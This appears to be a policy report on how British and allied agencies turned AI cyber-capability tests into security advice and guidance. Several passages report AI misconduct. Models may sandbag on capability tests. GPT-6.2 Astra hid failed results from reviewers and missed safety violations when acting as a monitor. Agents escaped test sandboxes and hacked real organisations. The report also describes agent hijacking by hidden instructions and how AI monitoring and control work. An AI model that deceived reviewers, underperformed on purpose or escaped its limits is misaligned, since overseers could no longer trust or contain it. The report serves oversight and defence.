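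### From a practice network to a real one

The most common objection to all these scores is that no one defends the ranges during the test. The Last Ones has no security staff and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a model can keep trying attacks that are easy to detect. AISI acknowledged in April that it could not say whether Mythos would succeed against a well-defended system, and promised ranges with active monitoring and real-time response. Zero Energy only partly fulfills that promise, because it has software that blocks some attacks automatically but no person or AI system to investigate an alert and disconnect the intruder.

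The objection is weaker for organisations without overnight security staff. An attack that began at six in the evening and took GPT-6.2 Astra's median time would finish at about half past nine the next morning. Large banks monitor their networks through the night, but many councils and small manufacturers don't, so an undefended range may fairly represent their networks at a weekend.

Zero Energy is also unrealistically small, with no real users and none of the forgotten old machines that accumulate in most companies. It runs entirely on the company's own computers, whereas most organisations now rely on cloud services to manage logins and security. Some of these differences make the test harder, because real employees click on bad links and reuse passwords, and old machines often have unpatched flaws. A model that could get through Zero Energy might find a messy real network easier to enter,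 even if it then had more trouble finding its way around.

AISI's scores can also understate what a model can do. A model's results depend on its scaffold, the software that gives it tools and helps it keep track of its work, and AISI uses a simple one for its short tasks. A determined attacker might build a better one, spend more on tokens or step in when the model got stuck. AISI's testers therefore treat a score as evidence of the least a model can do under their conditions. This is reasonable when a model succeeds, but a low score is harder to interpret because the model could be underperforming on purpose. AISI found in 2025 that models could sometimes do this when asked. It had no evidence of a model doing so unprompted, but if that did happen, tests of dangerous abilities would be a likely place for it to start.

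Larger token budgets affect the trend as well as individual scores, because newer models make better use of extra tokens than older ones. A fixed limit of 2.5 million tokens makes results comparable but probably makes progress look slower than it is. AISI accepts this drawback for its time horizons and uses the ranges, which have much larger budgets, to show what models can do with more tokens.

Irregular's FrontierCyber benchmark, which tests models on attacking real software and hardware, gives a partial measure of how well they can hack. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the success rate on easy challenges rose from 14% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% with GPT-6 Astra. It rose from 15% to 30% on medium challenges and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any challenges in the top category, Elite.

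Irregular's figures suggest that GPT-6 Astra is a large improvement on its predecessor, with plenty of targets still out of reach. The difference looks more dramatic in AISI's results from Zero Energy, where Astra succeeded every time and its predecessor never did. A single range with a single goal tends to exaggerate such differences, because a slight increase in ability can raise a model's score from zero to 100%. Results from more ranges and from defenders would help. Britain has begun to try models on live government systems, as *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes.

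The attacks the NCSC sees are another check, and they look rather different from AISI's hardest tests. In November 2026 the NCSC reported that attacks using AI had risen markedly since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) quotes its finding that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel". The attackers were combining freely available hacking tools with cheap open-weight models or illegally resold access to closed ones. AI made their attacks faster and more persistent, and the organisations they attacked had neglected basic precautions.

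AISI's more ordinary results would have been a better guide to those attacks than Zero Energy. By summer it had shown that open-weight models could carry out much of an attack on a weakly defended network, at low cost and with few refusals. The NCSC's advice to organisations with such networks applies whether or not a model can invent a new technique. But while current models exploit old flaws faster, free models as good as GPT-6.2 Astra may follow within months. An organisation that has only fixed its passwords by then will not be prepared for attacks more advanced than those of 2026.

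## How test findings reach the people who must act

AISI's test results rarely go directly to the hospitals and power companies that may need to act on them. Usually the NCSC turns the results into advice, and ministers and regulators repeat that advice to companies. Each step is public, so outsiders can trace how a finding changes along the way. Findings that seem too dangerous to publish go from developers to intelligence agencies instead. Developers did this in 2026 with weaknesses in the cryptography that protects the internet, and no AI institute was visibly involved.

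### One British finding, from test to advice

In early 2026 AISI reported how seven models had performed in two of its cyber ranges, according to AISI's *Cyber and Autonomous Systems*. It then wrote a blog post with the NCSC, "Why cyber defenders need to be ready for frontier AI", which was on the NCSC's website by mid-April. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* says the post recommends that defenders use AI to make systems harder to break into, to detect and investigate threats, and to automate the response.

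Verik Editorial's *The Architecture That Was Named* quotes the post's main figures. The best model got about halfway through the 32-step attack on The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network, for about £65 an attempt. Eighteen months earlier, the best model had completed fewer than two steps. The best single run reached step 22, but the early steps are quicker. An expert would need about 6 hours for those 22 steps, out of the 14 hours the post estimates for the whole attack (AISI has elsewhere said 20).

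The post concludes from this that "the limiting factor is increasingly funding, not expertise". The models worked without human help or specialist tools, which supports the claim. But nobody defended the range, and an attacker on a defended network might still need expertise to avoid detection.

The post mostly recommends basic security measures. Organisations should know what machines and software they have, control who can use them, set them up securely and keep good logs. They should also treat any AI security tool as a possible target for attackers.

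These figures went out of date almost at once, because Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in the second week of April. On 15 April the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, and the security minister, Dan Jarvis, sent business leaders an open letter. Kendall and Jarvis (2026), in *AI cyber threats*, wrote that AISI had found Mythos "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any earlier model it had assessed. They asked companies to do three things:

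1. Discuss cyber risk at board level, and rehearse the response to a serious attack.
2. Get certified under Cyber Essentials, a government-backed scheme that covers basic protections such as updates and passwords.
3. Follow the NCSC's advice and join Early Warning, its free service that alerts organisations to possible attacks.

Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, made a similar appeal in the Financial Times at the same time, according to techUK's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026). According to dig.watch's *UK's NCSC chief warns frontier AI will speed up cybersecurity threats*, Horne has also argued that AI will make software flaws easier, faster and cheaper to find and exploit, though the long-term effect could be good if software suppliers use the same tools.

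#### What AISI measured and what others judged

The post and the letter mix test results with judgments about attackers, and a busy executive could easily treat the results and judgments as the same kind of evidence.

| Claim | Where it appears | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The best model completes about half of a simulated attack | Joint post | AISI's measurement |
| Money is replacing expertise as the main limit on attackers | Joint post | Inference from the models' scores and costs |
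| AI will amplify the strengths and weaknesses of an organisation's security | Joint post | Judgment; the ranges did not compare well-run and badly run organisations |
| Mythos is better at hacking than earlier models | Open letter | AISI's measurement |
| Models' capabilities double every four months | Open letter | AISI's estimate from a trend |
| Criminals will attack ordinary companies of every size | Open letter | Judgment about criminals' behaviour |

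The doubling time was the AISI finding that changed most when ministers repeated it. In their letter, they wrote that capabilities were doubling every four months, "compared to every 8 months previously", which sounds as if progress had suddenly become twice as fast. But the eight months had been an upper bound, so part of the change came from a better estimate of an existing trend. AISI's figure was also for hacking tasks, while the ministers applied it to "frontier model capabilities" in general.

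About a week later Ofcom, the communications regulator, passed the Mythos result on to operators of essential services. It described the model as "incrementally more capable" at exploiting vulnerabilities, where ministers had written "substantially". Either word is defensible, because Mythos completed only about six more steps than its predecessor on average but was the first model to finish the attack. The operators may have taken Ofcom's letter more seriously than the ministers' because Ofcom can enforce security rules on them.

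Unlike AISI's scores, the NCSC's threat assessments are judgements that analysts make by combining intelligence, past attacks and technical knowledge. The analysts express their confidence in set phrases. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), part of its annual review, the NCSC considers it "highly likely" that AI will increase the speed, scale and efficiency of attacks, which in British intelligence usage means a probability of roughly 80% to 90%. In the same review, it judges that AI is unlikely to change attackers' goals fundamentally, something a cyber range test couldn't show. Outsiders can't repeat the analysis as they might repeat a test, because some of the evidence is secret.

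#### Did the tests change the advice?

Kendall and Jarvis told companies that the protections against AI-driven attacks are the same as those against ordinary attacks. If so, AISI's tests added little to the content of the advice. The tests were useful because they gave boards a reason to follow it now, after many had put it off for years.

By December the advice had become more demanding. In its 1 December post on the Zero Energy result, the NCSC advised organisations to connect fewer systems to the internet and to install patches within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. Few organisations can safely patch everything that fast, so connecting fewer systems may matter more. Owners have more time to patch a machine that attackers cannot reach from the internet.

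### The Five Eyes statement

*The AI shift in cyber risk*, published by the Five Eyes countries' cyber security agencies on 22 June 2026, predicts that frontier models will fundamentally transform both attack and defence. It tells leaders, "The timeline is not years, it is months", which is much shorter than most had planned for.

Six officials signed the statement: the heads of the national cyber security centres of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, the acting director of CISA, and the head of the NSA's cyber security directorate. No AI institute signed it, although at least four of the five countries had one. The statement cites no institute's tests or other evidence for its timeline, so readers have to take the forecast on the agencies' authority. AISI's results were available to the NCSC and could have influenced the wording.

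That was a missed opportunity, because AISI had published results that would have supported the warning. The agencies could have mentioned that Mythos had finished a simulated attack that no model could finish two months earlier, which would have given sceptical boards something to check. They may have preferred a short text that six organisations could approve quickly, and a statement based on one model's score might have become outdated.

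The agencies recommend that organisations reduce their exposure to the internet, patch faster, replace unsupported systems, tighten control over accounts and prepare for incidents. They acknowledge that these five actions are not new. They also advise organisations to use AI in their own defences.

Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reported in September that software makers had issued patches at record rates since the agencies' warning, but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. The NCSC later reported a rise that began that month, three months after the warning, which is consistent with the forecast of "months, not years". But the rise came from faster attacks on old weaknesses, which falls short of the fundamental transformation that the agencies predicted.

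### New Zealand's guidance

New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre got its evidence about Mythos from the developer, Anthropic. Its paper *The implications of Frontier AI models for cyber defence*, published on 23 April 2026, cites the company's claim that Mythos could find zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the software's maker) and turn them into working attacks. The paper does not mention AISI's evaluation, which British ministers had cited eight days earlier.

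The guidance gives senior leaders questions to put to their security teams. They might ask whether the organisation could cope with patching more often, and what happened the last time it rehearsed an incident. Such questions are probably more useful than a test score to a chief executive, who can use them to start a conversation without knowing anything about AI.

The guidance's comparison of Mythos with other models showed the drawback of relying on a developer's account. It said that other models could also find flaws but that turning a flaw into an attack was not automatic for them. Within weeks, AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about as good at hacking as Mythos. An agency with its own testers, or regular access to someone else's, could have corrected the guidance quickly.

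A second document, *Frontier AI* (2026) from New Zealand's NCSC, followed on 18 June, this time for network defenders. It advises them to assume that attackers will get in, and to watch for unusual behaviour inside the network as well as at its edge. It also warns that organisations using AI to search their own code must still discard false alarms, decide which flaws matter most and repair the causes.

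By then, New Zealand's NCSC was using frontier models itself and working with their providers to understand the risks, according to its *Leaders of Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Call to Action* (2026). It also worked with software vendors who had been testing the models. A small country can gain a fair amount of expertise this way without founding an institute, but the developers then choose much of what its officials see.

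### Two warnings in November

Britain's agency and institute each issued a grave warning in November 2026, about different dangers. NCSC's *Cyber chief* warned that the country would face AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. It blamed "tech on the cheap", meaning years of underinvestment that had left old weaknesses for AI to find, and called on organisations to invest urgently in resilience.

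The NCSC had recently published *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, which assesses current threats and how they are likely to develop up to 2028. It covers the same two years as the warning, so the warning probably draws on it. The argument does not depend on much further progress in AI, because if current models can already exploit old flaws cheaply, a water company with fifteen-year-old computers is already in danger.

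AISI's warning was a four-page letter to the prime minister, dated 29 November, which Downing Street published the next day as *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). Two of AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, signed the letter, which was mainly about loss of control. In *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*, Faisal (2026) reports their view that nobody yet knows how to make a model behave reliably as its developers want.

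De Zoete and Burnikell feared that AI systems would take over more of the development of their successors while people became less able to monitor them. Part of their evidence came from the developers' own use of AI. Anthropic reported that AI led 26% of its research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. OpenAI valued its research agents' use in September at about twice its researchers' pay, excluding shares.

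Faisal also describes AISI's evaluation of GPT-6.2 Astra, in which the model hid failed results from reviewers. When AISI had it review transcripts containing known safety violations, it missed them in 19% of cases, and in 51% when it could also see a chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. One popular plan for oversight is to have AI models check one another, and these results suggest that giving the checker more to read can make it worse at finding violations.

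The NCSC's forecast is easier to test, since by the end of 2028 everyone should know whether such attacks have happened. AISI's forecast is more tentative. Its directors can measure how models behave now, but the letter is about more capable systems that nobody has built yet. A reader could accept all of AISI's measurements and still disagree about how fast those systems will arrive or how well new safety methods will work.

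The letter got a quick response because it went to one person who could act. On the day it was published, Burnham announced an AI Cabinet committee, which he will chair, and offered AISI's expertise to other countries. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026), he also asked for a rapid review of every department's cyber defences. He cited a recent attack on the Department for Work and Pensions. Investigators were still examining it, but he thought the attackers had probably used AI. The NCSC's warning, by contrast, depends on thousands of boards finding money for repairs themselves, though the Budget did provide another £500 million for AI testing, AI-powered defences, and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils.

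### The cryptography disclosure

Some of the cryptographic methods that keep internet messages secret and prove who sent them have weaknesses, which Anthropic and OpenAI discovered independently when their researchers tested models that were not yet public. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said they had promptly reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely about what to disclose and when.

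On 2 December three US bodies, including the NSA and CISA, publicly announced that American companies had made discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. They said they saw no immediate and widespread threat. The same day the NSA issued its own notice, which described "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) notes that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements.

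The two notices may not conflict. The NSA was addressing the operators of the country's most sensitive networks, whose information may have to stay secret for decades. A hostile state can record encrypted traffic today and decrypt it once it learns how, so a weakness that poses no danger to online shopping could still expose a spy's identity. But a company that read both notices on 2 December had no way to tell which one applied to it.

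Britain's NCSC learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, told journalists on 3 December that the discovery was new and valid (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He would not name the algorithms, and he referred journalists to the NSA for questions about who had made the discovery and why the details were secret. He saw no immediate threat and did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery.

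Two days later the companies confirmed that the discoveries were theirs, but still withheld the names of the algorithms, their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They have also restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models.

Withholding this much would be hard to justify for an ordinary software flaw, because users have to know which product to patch. In this case, a fix was already available in NIST's published standards for post-quantum cryptography, which uses different mathematics and was designed to resist future quantum computers. Anthropic and OpenAI say the weaknesses do not affect these standards, so organisations can protect themselves by switching to them without learning what is wrong with the old methods. But naming an algorithm would show every capable laboratory where to direct its own models.

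Secrecy still makes it harder for defenders to plan. Switching can take years, and an organisation with hundreds of systems would like to know which to change first. NCSC's *Cryptographic agility* (2026) recommends keeping up with cryptography that is changing faster than people are used to, but the agency has not changed its timetable, which calls for organisations to move their highest-priority systems by the end of 2030. Anthropic and OpenAI, which know what the weaknesses are, plan to finish switching in the first half of 2027. Whitehouse said that about 70% of British internet traffic already has post-quantum protection, so much of the remaining work is probably in older and more specialised systems.

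No AI institute had a visible part in any of this. The companies' statement mentions NIST only for its standards and does not name CAISI, the AI institute within NIST. Whitehouse said the NCSC heard from its American partner, although AISI regularly tests both companies' unreleased models and could in principle have heard from the companies directly. Either institute may have helped in secret, but the British government does not seem to have learned of one of the year's most serious AI findings from AISI, its best-known source of early warning about AI.

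### Deciding whether to keep a flaw secret

The NSA and the NCSC's parent, GCHQ, are also spy agencies, so both have a reason to leave a weakness unrepaired. They may lose a way to read a hostile state's messages if they help everyone repair a flaw, but keeping it secret leaves their own citizens at risk if someone else finds it.

The worst known loss from such a bet involved a flaw in Microsoft Windows that the NSA reportedly used for more than five years. Someone then stole the agency's attack code, and a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published it in April 2017. Microsoft had issued a patch in March, after a warning from the NSA, but many organisations had not installed it. In May, attackers used the code in WannaCry, malicious software that disrupted about a third of England's hospital and other health trusts.

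Both governments have published a procedure for making these decisions. GCHQ calls the British procedure the Equities Process, and the American equivalent is the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. "Equities" here means the competing interests of spies, defenders and the public.

| | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Published by | GCHQ, in 2018 | The White House, in 2017 |
| Usual outcome | Disclosure to whoever can repair the flaw | The same |
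| Who decides | Technical experts from the intelligence agencies, including the NCSC | A board from about ten departments and agencies; the NSA runs its secretariat |
| If they disagree | A GCHQ board, then a committee under the NCSC's head; rare cases can go to the foreign secretary | The board votes, and an agency that loses can appeal through the National Security Council |
| Flaws kept secret | Reviewed at least once a year | Reconsidered every year |
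| Notable exception | Flaws that a partner country has already considered and then shared | Flaws that agreements with foreign or private partners restrict |

The American board includes departments without intelligence services, such as Commerce, so businesses' interests get some weight. The British process gives the head of the NCSC a leading role, but that person works for GCHQ. Neither government publishes enough for outsiders to judge individual decisions. In 2015 the NSA said it had disclosed more than 91% of the flaws that went through its internal review. It did not say how serious the rest were, or whether it had used any of the 91% before disclosing them.

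The exceptions matter for the December case. Britain learned of the cryptographic weaknesses from a partner, so its own process may not have applied. Two private companies found the weaknesses, and the US government could influence what they published but would have struggled to keep them silent if they disagreed. Both procedures also seem designed for software and hardware products, but when thousands of products share a weakness in mathematics, there is no single maker to notify.

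It isn't publicly known whether flaws that models find in institutes' tests go through either process. Both processes are older than the institutes. AISI is outside GCHQ, so if its testers report a new flaw straight to the software's maker, the British process does not have to begin. If they tell the NCSC first, GCHQ's experts might consider it. In the United States, the process should cover anything the NSA finds in its classified tests, and it could cover CAISI's findings through the Commerce Department. In June, President Trump ordered a clearinghouse that coordinates repairs, but his order does not explain how the clearinghouse fits with the older process.

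The number of flaws is another problem. The American board normally meets once a month, which was reasonable when people found flaws slowly. A good model might find hundreds in a week. Officials could send most of them straight to the makers and discuss only the few with obvious intelligence value, but those few would often be the most dangerous to leave unrepaired.

The agencies argue that they disclose most flaws and that the rest help them stop terrorists and hostile states. In 2019, for example, the NCSC told Microsoft about BlueKeep, a Windows flaw that attackers might have used for another attack like WannaCry. Defenders also benefit from working with people who break into systems, because those colleagues know which flaws are worth exploiting.

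The cryptography episode is some further evidence in the agencies' favour. The NSA urged the most sensitive American networks to switch immediately, and the NCSC insisted that its deadlines were not optional, whereas an agency that cared only about spying would have kept quiet. But both agencies will know about the weaknesses for years while slower organisations, including foreign ones, keep using the old methods. The public evidence fits an agency that wants to protect its own side first and is willing to read other people's messages in the meantime.

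AISI could remove some of the doubt in Britain by publishing a rule for handling flaws found in its tests. The simplest rule would be to tell the maker and the NCSC at the same time, with a fixed date by which the maker must be told even if intelligence officials object. GCHQ would lose a few opportunities to exploit flaws, but software makers, and developers deciding whether to share an unreleased model, would have less reason to worry about where AISI's findings go.

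## Writing guidance on securing AI systems

Many weaknesses in AI systems come from the way thousands of organisations connect a model to their own files and tools, so testers can't report them to a single maker as they would a flaw in one product. Cyber security agencies deal with these weaknesses by publishing guidance, and have published a lot of it since 2023, mostly without the AI institutes. Only one of the main joint texts has an AI institute among its authors. CAISSI, the US center, wrote it with the NSA and CISA in October 2026, after AI agents at several companies had escaped their test environments and broken into real organisations.

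### How agencies write together

Usually one agency drafts a text, others comment on it, and those that approve add their names. American agencies call this co-sealing. In May 2026 the NSA joined Australia's cyber agency in releasing guidance on AI agents, and four more agencies co-sealed it, according to Security on Screen's *NSA joins the ASD’s ACSC and others to release guidance*. New Zealand's NCSC lists all six as co-authors. Readers can therefore see which agencies support a text, but not how much each wrote.

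Joint guidance lets a bank with offices in London, Sydney and Toronto follow one document instead of three, and it gives small agencies advice they might not have had the staff to write. But every agency has to accept every sentence, which favours general advice and probably keeps out firm statements about particular models or the results of secret tests.

Signing the guidance does not make it legally binding. A company can ignore the advice without breaking the law unless a body with power over the company requires it to comply. A regulator may judge companies by the advice, or a government department may require its suppliers to follow it. CISA may also include parts of it in a binding order to federal civilian agencies.

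### The guidelines of November 2023

The NCSC and CISA led work on the first widely supported text, "Guidelines for Secure AI System Development", published in November 2023. The British government says 19 international partners endorsed it. They included agencies from every G7 country, such as France's ANSSI and the office that then ran Japan's cyber security policy. Agencies from countries as varied as Chile, Nigeria and Singapore also endorsed it.

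The guidelines follow an AI system through four stages:

1. **Secure design.** Work out who might attack the system and how, and weigh security when choosing a model.
2. **Secure development.** Check where data and software come from, and keep records of data, models and prompts (the instructions people give a model).
3. **Secure deployment.** Protect the computers and the model, plan for incidents, and release the system only after testing its security.
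4. **Secure operation and maintenance.** Watch what goes in and how the system behaves, update it safely, and share lessons with others.

Most of this would be good advice for any software. The agencies' more pointed message was that the companies that provide AI systems should be responsible for their security, because a customer often can't see inside a model and couldn't repair it anyway.

No AI institute signed the November 2023 guidance, because governments were only just setting up the first institutes. The agencies kept issuing guidance without an institute's signature after the institutes had staff. CISA's list of AI guidance includes "Deploying AI Systems Securely", which is for organisations that run AI systems someone else built. The NSA's AI Security Center led that work. NSA press releases also record joint advice on protecting AI data in May 2025 and on using AI in operational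 technology (the computers that control machinery such as pumps and factory lines) in December 2025.

### From a British code to a European standard

Britain turned the 2023 guidelines into a code of practice that organisations can check themselves against. The science department based a draft on the guidelines, as the UK government's *A call for views on the cyber security of AI* explains, and consulted on it from May to August 2024. According to the UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), 80% of respondents endorsed the plan, and support for individual principles ranged from 83% to 90%. Respondents chose to take part, so these figures are weak evidence of what other companies would do. The final code, published on 31 January 2025, has 13 principles, one more than the draft.

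The government always intended the code for international use, so it submitted the text to ETSI, a standards organisation in France with more than 900 members and one of three that the European Union officially recognises. ETSI issued a first version in April 2025. After a three-month approval procedure, it adopted the text as a European standard, EN 304 223, on 8 December. National standards bodies then had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standards.

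ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2025) has the same 13 principles as the British text, in the same order, and most of the detailed provisions are identical. The additions are mainly cross-references, such as notes on how the roles correspond to those in the EU's AI Act. British officials wrote this European standard almost alone, which is unusual, particularly since Britain left the EU.

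| Phase | What the 13 principles cover |
|---|---|
| Design | Training staff about AI threats; designing for security as well as performance; assessing risks; keeping people responsible |
| Development | Tracking models and data; securing infrastructure; checking suppliers; documenting; testing |
| Deployment | Telling users how the system uses their data and where it may fail |
| Maintenance | Installing updates; monitoring behaviour |
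| End of life | Disposing of models and data securely |

Each principle in the code contains provisions that use "shall" for requirements or "should" for recommendations. The code is voluntary, so even the requirements bind only those who want to say they follow it.

ETSI assigns the provisions to roles. A *developer* creates or adapts a model or system, and a *system operator* puts one to use in its own organisation. Three of the requirements give a fair idea of the rest:

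- An AI system that connects to other systems gets only the permissions it needs to work, and developers and operators assess the risk of each.
- The operator tests the system before putting it into use, with the developer's help.
- The operator keeps a log of what the system and its users do, so that investigators can reconstruct an incident.

Some requirements are specific to AI, such as recording where public training data came from. Attackers can poison a model by planting harmful material in the public web pages that developers use for training, and developers usually discover this late, if at all. ETSI asks them to record at least the source and the date, which would let them check whether a page later reported as poisoned was in the training data.

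The standard is weaker in two places. Operators choose controls based partly on cost and their organisation's risk tolerance, so two companies with the same system could protect it very differently and both comply. ETSI's introduction also lists hidden instructions among the risks that set AI apart from ordinary software, but the provisions cover them only under a general requirement to withstand attacks and unexpected inputs.

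#### Who did what

The science department was responsible for the code. The NCSC supplied the guidelines on which it was based, and officials from both reviewed each draft and worked together on the submission to ETSI, according to the UK government's *AI cyber security code of practice* (2025). UKAuthority's *DSIT publishes code of practice for cyber security of AI* quotes Ollie Whitehouse of the NCSC describing the code as something "we have produced in collaboration with global partners".

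AISI has no visible part in this history, although it belonged to the same department. In the statement announcing the code to the UK Parliament, the minister mentioned the institute only when promising a law on the most powerful models. The split made some sense, because the code is for any organisation that builds or runs an AI system and AISI had spent its first year on a few frontier models. But AISI's testers were getting round the safeguards of every model they tried, and could have told the drafters how much protection a model's own training provides.

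### Evidence from hijacked agents

In January 2025, the American institute published tests of *agent hijacking*, the use of hidden instructions to take control of an AI agent.

Staff tested an agent built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplaces from researchers at ETH Zurich. The agent had an ordinary task, and the material it read while working contained an attacker's request. They counted an attack as successful if the agent did what the attacker wanted. They also added attacker goals that were more harmful than those in AgentDojo, such as sending out large amounts of private data.

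The strongest existing attack worked 11% of the time, while attacks that testers developed for this particular model worked 81% of the time. A company that had run only the standard test would have thought its agent fairly safe, even though the test measured only resistance to existing attacks.

The institute then repeated attacks 25 times, since an attacker can usually try again easily. The average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If every attack had had the same 57% chance each time, 25 failures in a row would almost never happen, and the rate would have reached nearly 100%. So the agent must have been very resistant to some requests and very vulnerable to others. The average doesn't show which requests are in which group, and this matters a great deal for a bank or a hospital.

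Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now several generations old, so nobody should apply those percentages to current agents. But guidance writers still shouldn't advise organisations to trust an agent because it passed a published test, and they should put more effort into limiting what a hijacked agent could do. NIST has since begun work on standards for agents. Crowell's *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, lists this work, along with the EU's AI Act and US procurement rules, among the reasons to expect more demands on companies that use agents.

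### "Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services"

The Five Eyes cyber agencies published their first joint guidance on AI agents on 1 May 2026. The guidance is 30 pages long (Mayer Brown, *Multi Agency Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems*, 2026) and is for organisations that design, develop, deploy or operate agents (A&O Shearman, *CISA and ASDs ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems*, 2026). The six signatories were CISA and the NSA from the United States and the cyber agencies of Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. No AI institute signed it, though Britain, Canada and the United States each had one.

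A&O Shearman identifies three kinds of risk. An agent inherits the weaknesses of the language model inside it, including its trouble with hidden instructions. It also has a larger *attack surface*, because each tool, mailbox or database it can use gives an attacker another way in. Finally, it makes accountability harder. If an agent pays a false invoice after forty small steps, some of them by other agents, the company may struggle to work out which step went wrong or who should have noticed. The agencies add risks from the agent's own behaviour, which can do damage without an attacker.

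Their main advice is to build in security controls from the start, begin with lower-risk tasks, and extend the agent's work gradually. A news summary, *Five Eyes Agencies Issue Joint Guidance on Careful Adoption* (2026), presents a stricter version, in which organisations should never give agents broad or unrestricted access to sensitive data or critical systems, and should use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks.

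The two versions are compatible if the stricter one describes where an organisation should start. They would be hard to reconcile as permanent rules, because a company that never moves beyond harmless tasks cannot extend its use of agents. Both are cautious for a year in which companies were rushing to give agents broad access. They also fit the hijacking tests. If nobody can predict which hidden instructions an agent will obey, the safest course is to keep it away from anything whose loss would be serious.

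### The October 2026 guidance on training and testing

The May text mostly covered agents used in ordinary organisations. That summer's incidents began in the developers' own laboratories, where testers often remove a model's safeguards and give it hacking tools. Johnson (2026) reports in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that models from each of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta escaped from test environments and hacked real organisations or websites.

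On 16 October CAISSI, CISA and the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center responded with ten voluntary practices. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate very capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision, but the agencies say it may also suit organisations that deploy such agents.

#### A new kind of incident

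The agencies first had to define what had gone wrong. Federal law defines a cyber security incident, roughly, as an event that endangers information or a computer system. Because that definition focuses on the victim, it fits poorly when an agent leaves its sandbox but harms no one.

The agencies defined a *control incident* as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that undermine human oversight or the limits its operator set on the task. It counts even if nobody outside the laboratory notices any effect. The source of a control incident is always an AI system. A cyber security incident is instead defined by its target, a computer system, so an agent that breaks into another company's systems has caused both kinds of incident. An agent that makes an unauthorised payment may have caused only a control incident.

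"Nobody" includes attackers, so if an outsider hijacks an agent with hidden instructions, the agencies treat the agent's actions as instructed and the event as not primarily a control incident. This distinction is useful to researchers studying how often agents misbehave on their own. It is less useful in the first hour of an emergency, when staff can see that the agent is behaving oddly but can't yet tell why.

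Another category covers *near-misses*, events that could easily have become control incidents. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) explains that these are worth collecting because, while an accident shows what failed once, a series of near-misses can show what repeatedly comes close to failing.

A few days later, the NSA (2026) blurred the definition in its announcement, which describes control incidents as significant actions "with real-world impacts" outside the user's intent. A laboratory that relied on the announcement might not record an escape that harmed nobody, though the full text clearly counts it as a control incident.

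#### The ten practices

The agencies arrange the practices in the order in which an organisation would need them.

- **Prepare.** Give the agent access only to what the task requires, and route any network connection through a monitored gateway, ideally to a short list of approved addresses. Where possible, run each test on machines that nobody will use again. Tell the agent plainly what is out of bounds. Have a quick way to stop it, and rehearse using it.
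- **Detect.** Watch for unexpected activity, and check and protect the monitoring itself.
- **Respond.** Preserve the evidence, including logs that nobody can quietly alter, work out what the agent did, and shut down the unwanted activity.
- **Recover.** Find the root cause and strengthen containment before starting the agent again.
- **Report.** Work with anyone affected, notify the government and share information with the public.

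Much of this comes from ordinary network security, and the agencies cite NIST's existing frameworks throughout. More unusually, they ask laboratories to assume that agents will *frequently* find and exploit mistakes in their set-up. An agent that spends hours looking for any way to finish its task will probably find a careless setting the same day, whereas in ordinary security it might go unnoticed for years.

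According to Johnson, the agencies also want executives to hear about the risks and then take part personally in decisions to pause or restart work. An engineer with a deadline would find it hard to stop a training run that costs millions.

#### Outside auditors

The agencies recommend that laboratories work with independent auditors and evaluators, who can check the controls and the monitoring. Developers would reply that they already do, but critics complain that OpenAI and Anthropic rely too much on a few small research groups, such as METR and Redwood Research, and ask why the companies don't hire established security firms.

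Each side has a point, because METR understands how models behave and a firm that has spent twenty years investigating break-ins understands networks. The summer's escapes involved both model behaviour and networks, so the best audit team would have expertise in each. It would resemble AISI and the NCSC working together, or the three American bodies that wrote the guidance.

Monitoring is a harder problem for auditors. Chris Painter, METR's president, told Congress in October that frontier companies rely almost entirely on other AI systems to watch their models during tests, because people couldn't read all the data. Johnson presents the guidance as a warning against this, but the sentence he quotes covers only how to test the controls before use, with people as well as AI, and with AI only where a mistake couldn't harm critical systems. Security experts who spoke to his publication, CyberScoop,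 favour combining human oversight, technical controls and AI monitoring.

#### Voluntary, with pressure

The ten practices are voluntary. *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that two senators, Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds, had urged the administration to make safety standards and independent testing mandatory. The agencies published the practices two days after that story appeared.

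The ninth practice, notifying the government, is less optional than the rest. In the same month, according to Hoefer, the White House's Super Intelligence Force announced that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and it put a senior Pentagon official, Emil Michael, in charge of designing the process. A developer with a runaway agent in late October could therefore report voluntarily through the three agencies' own channels, but was apparently required to report to the White House, which had yet to provide details of its process.

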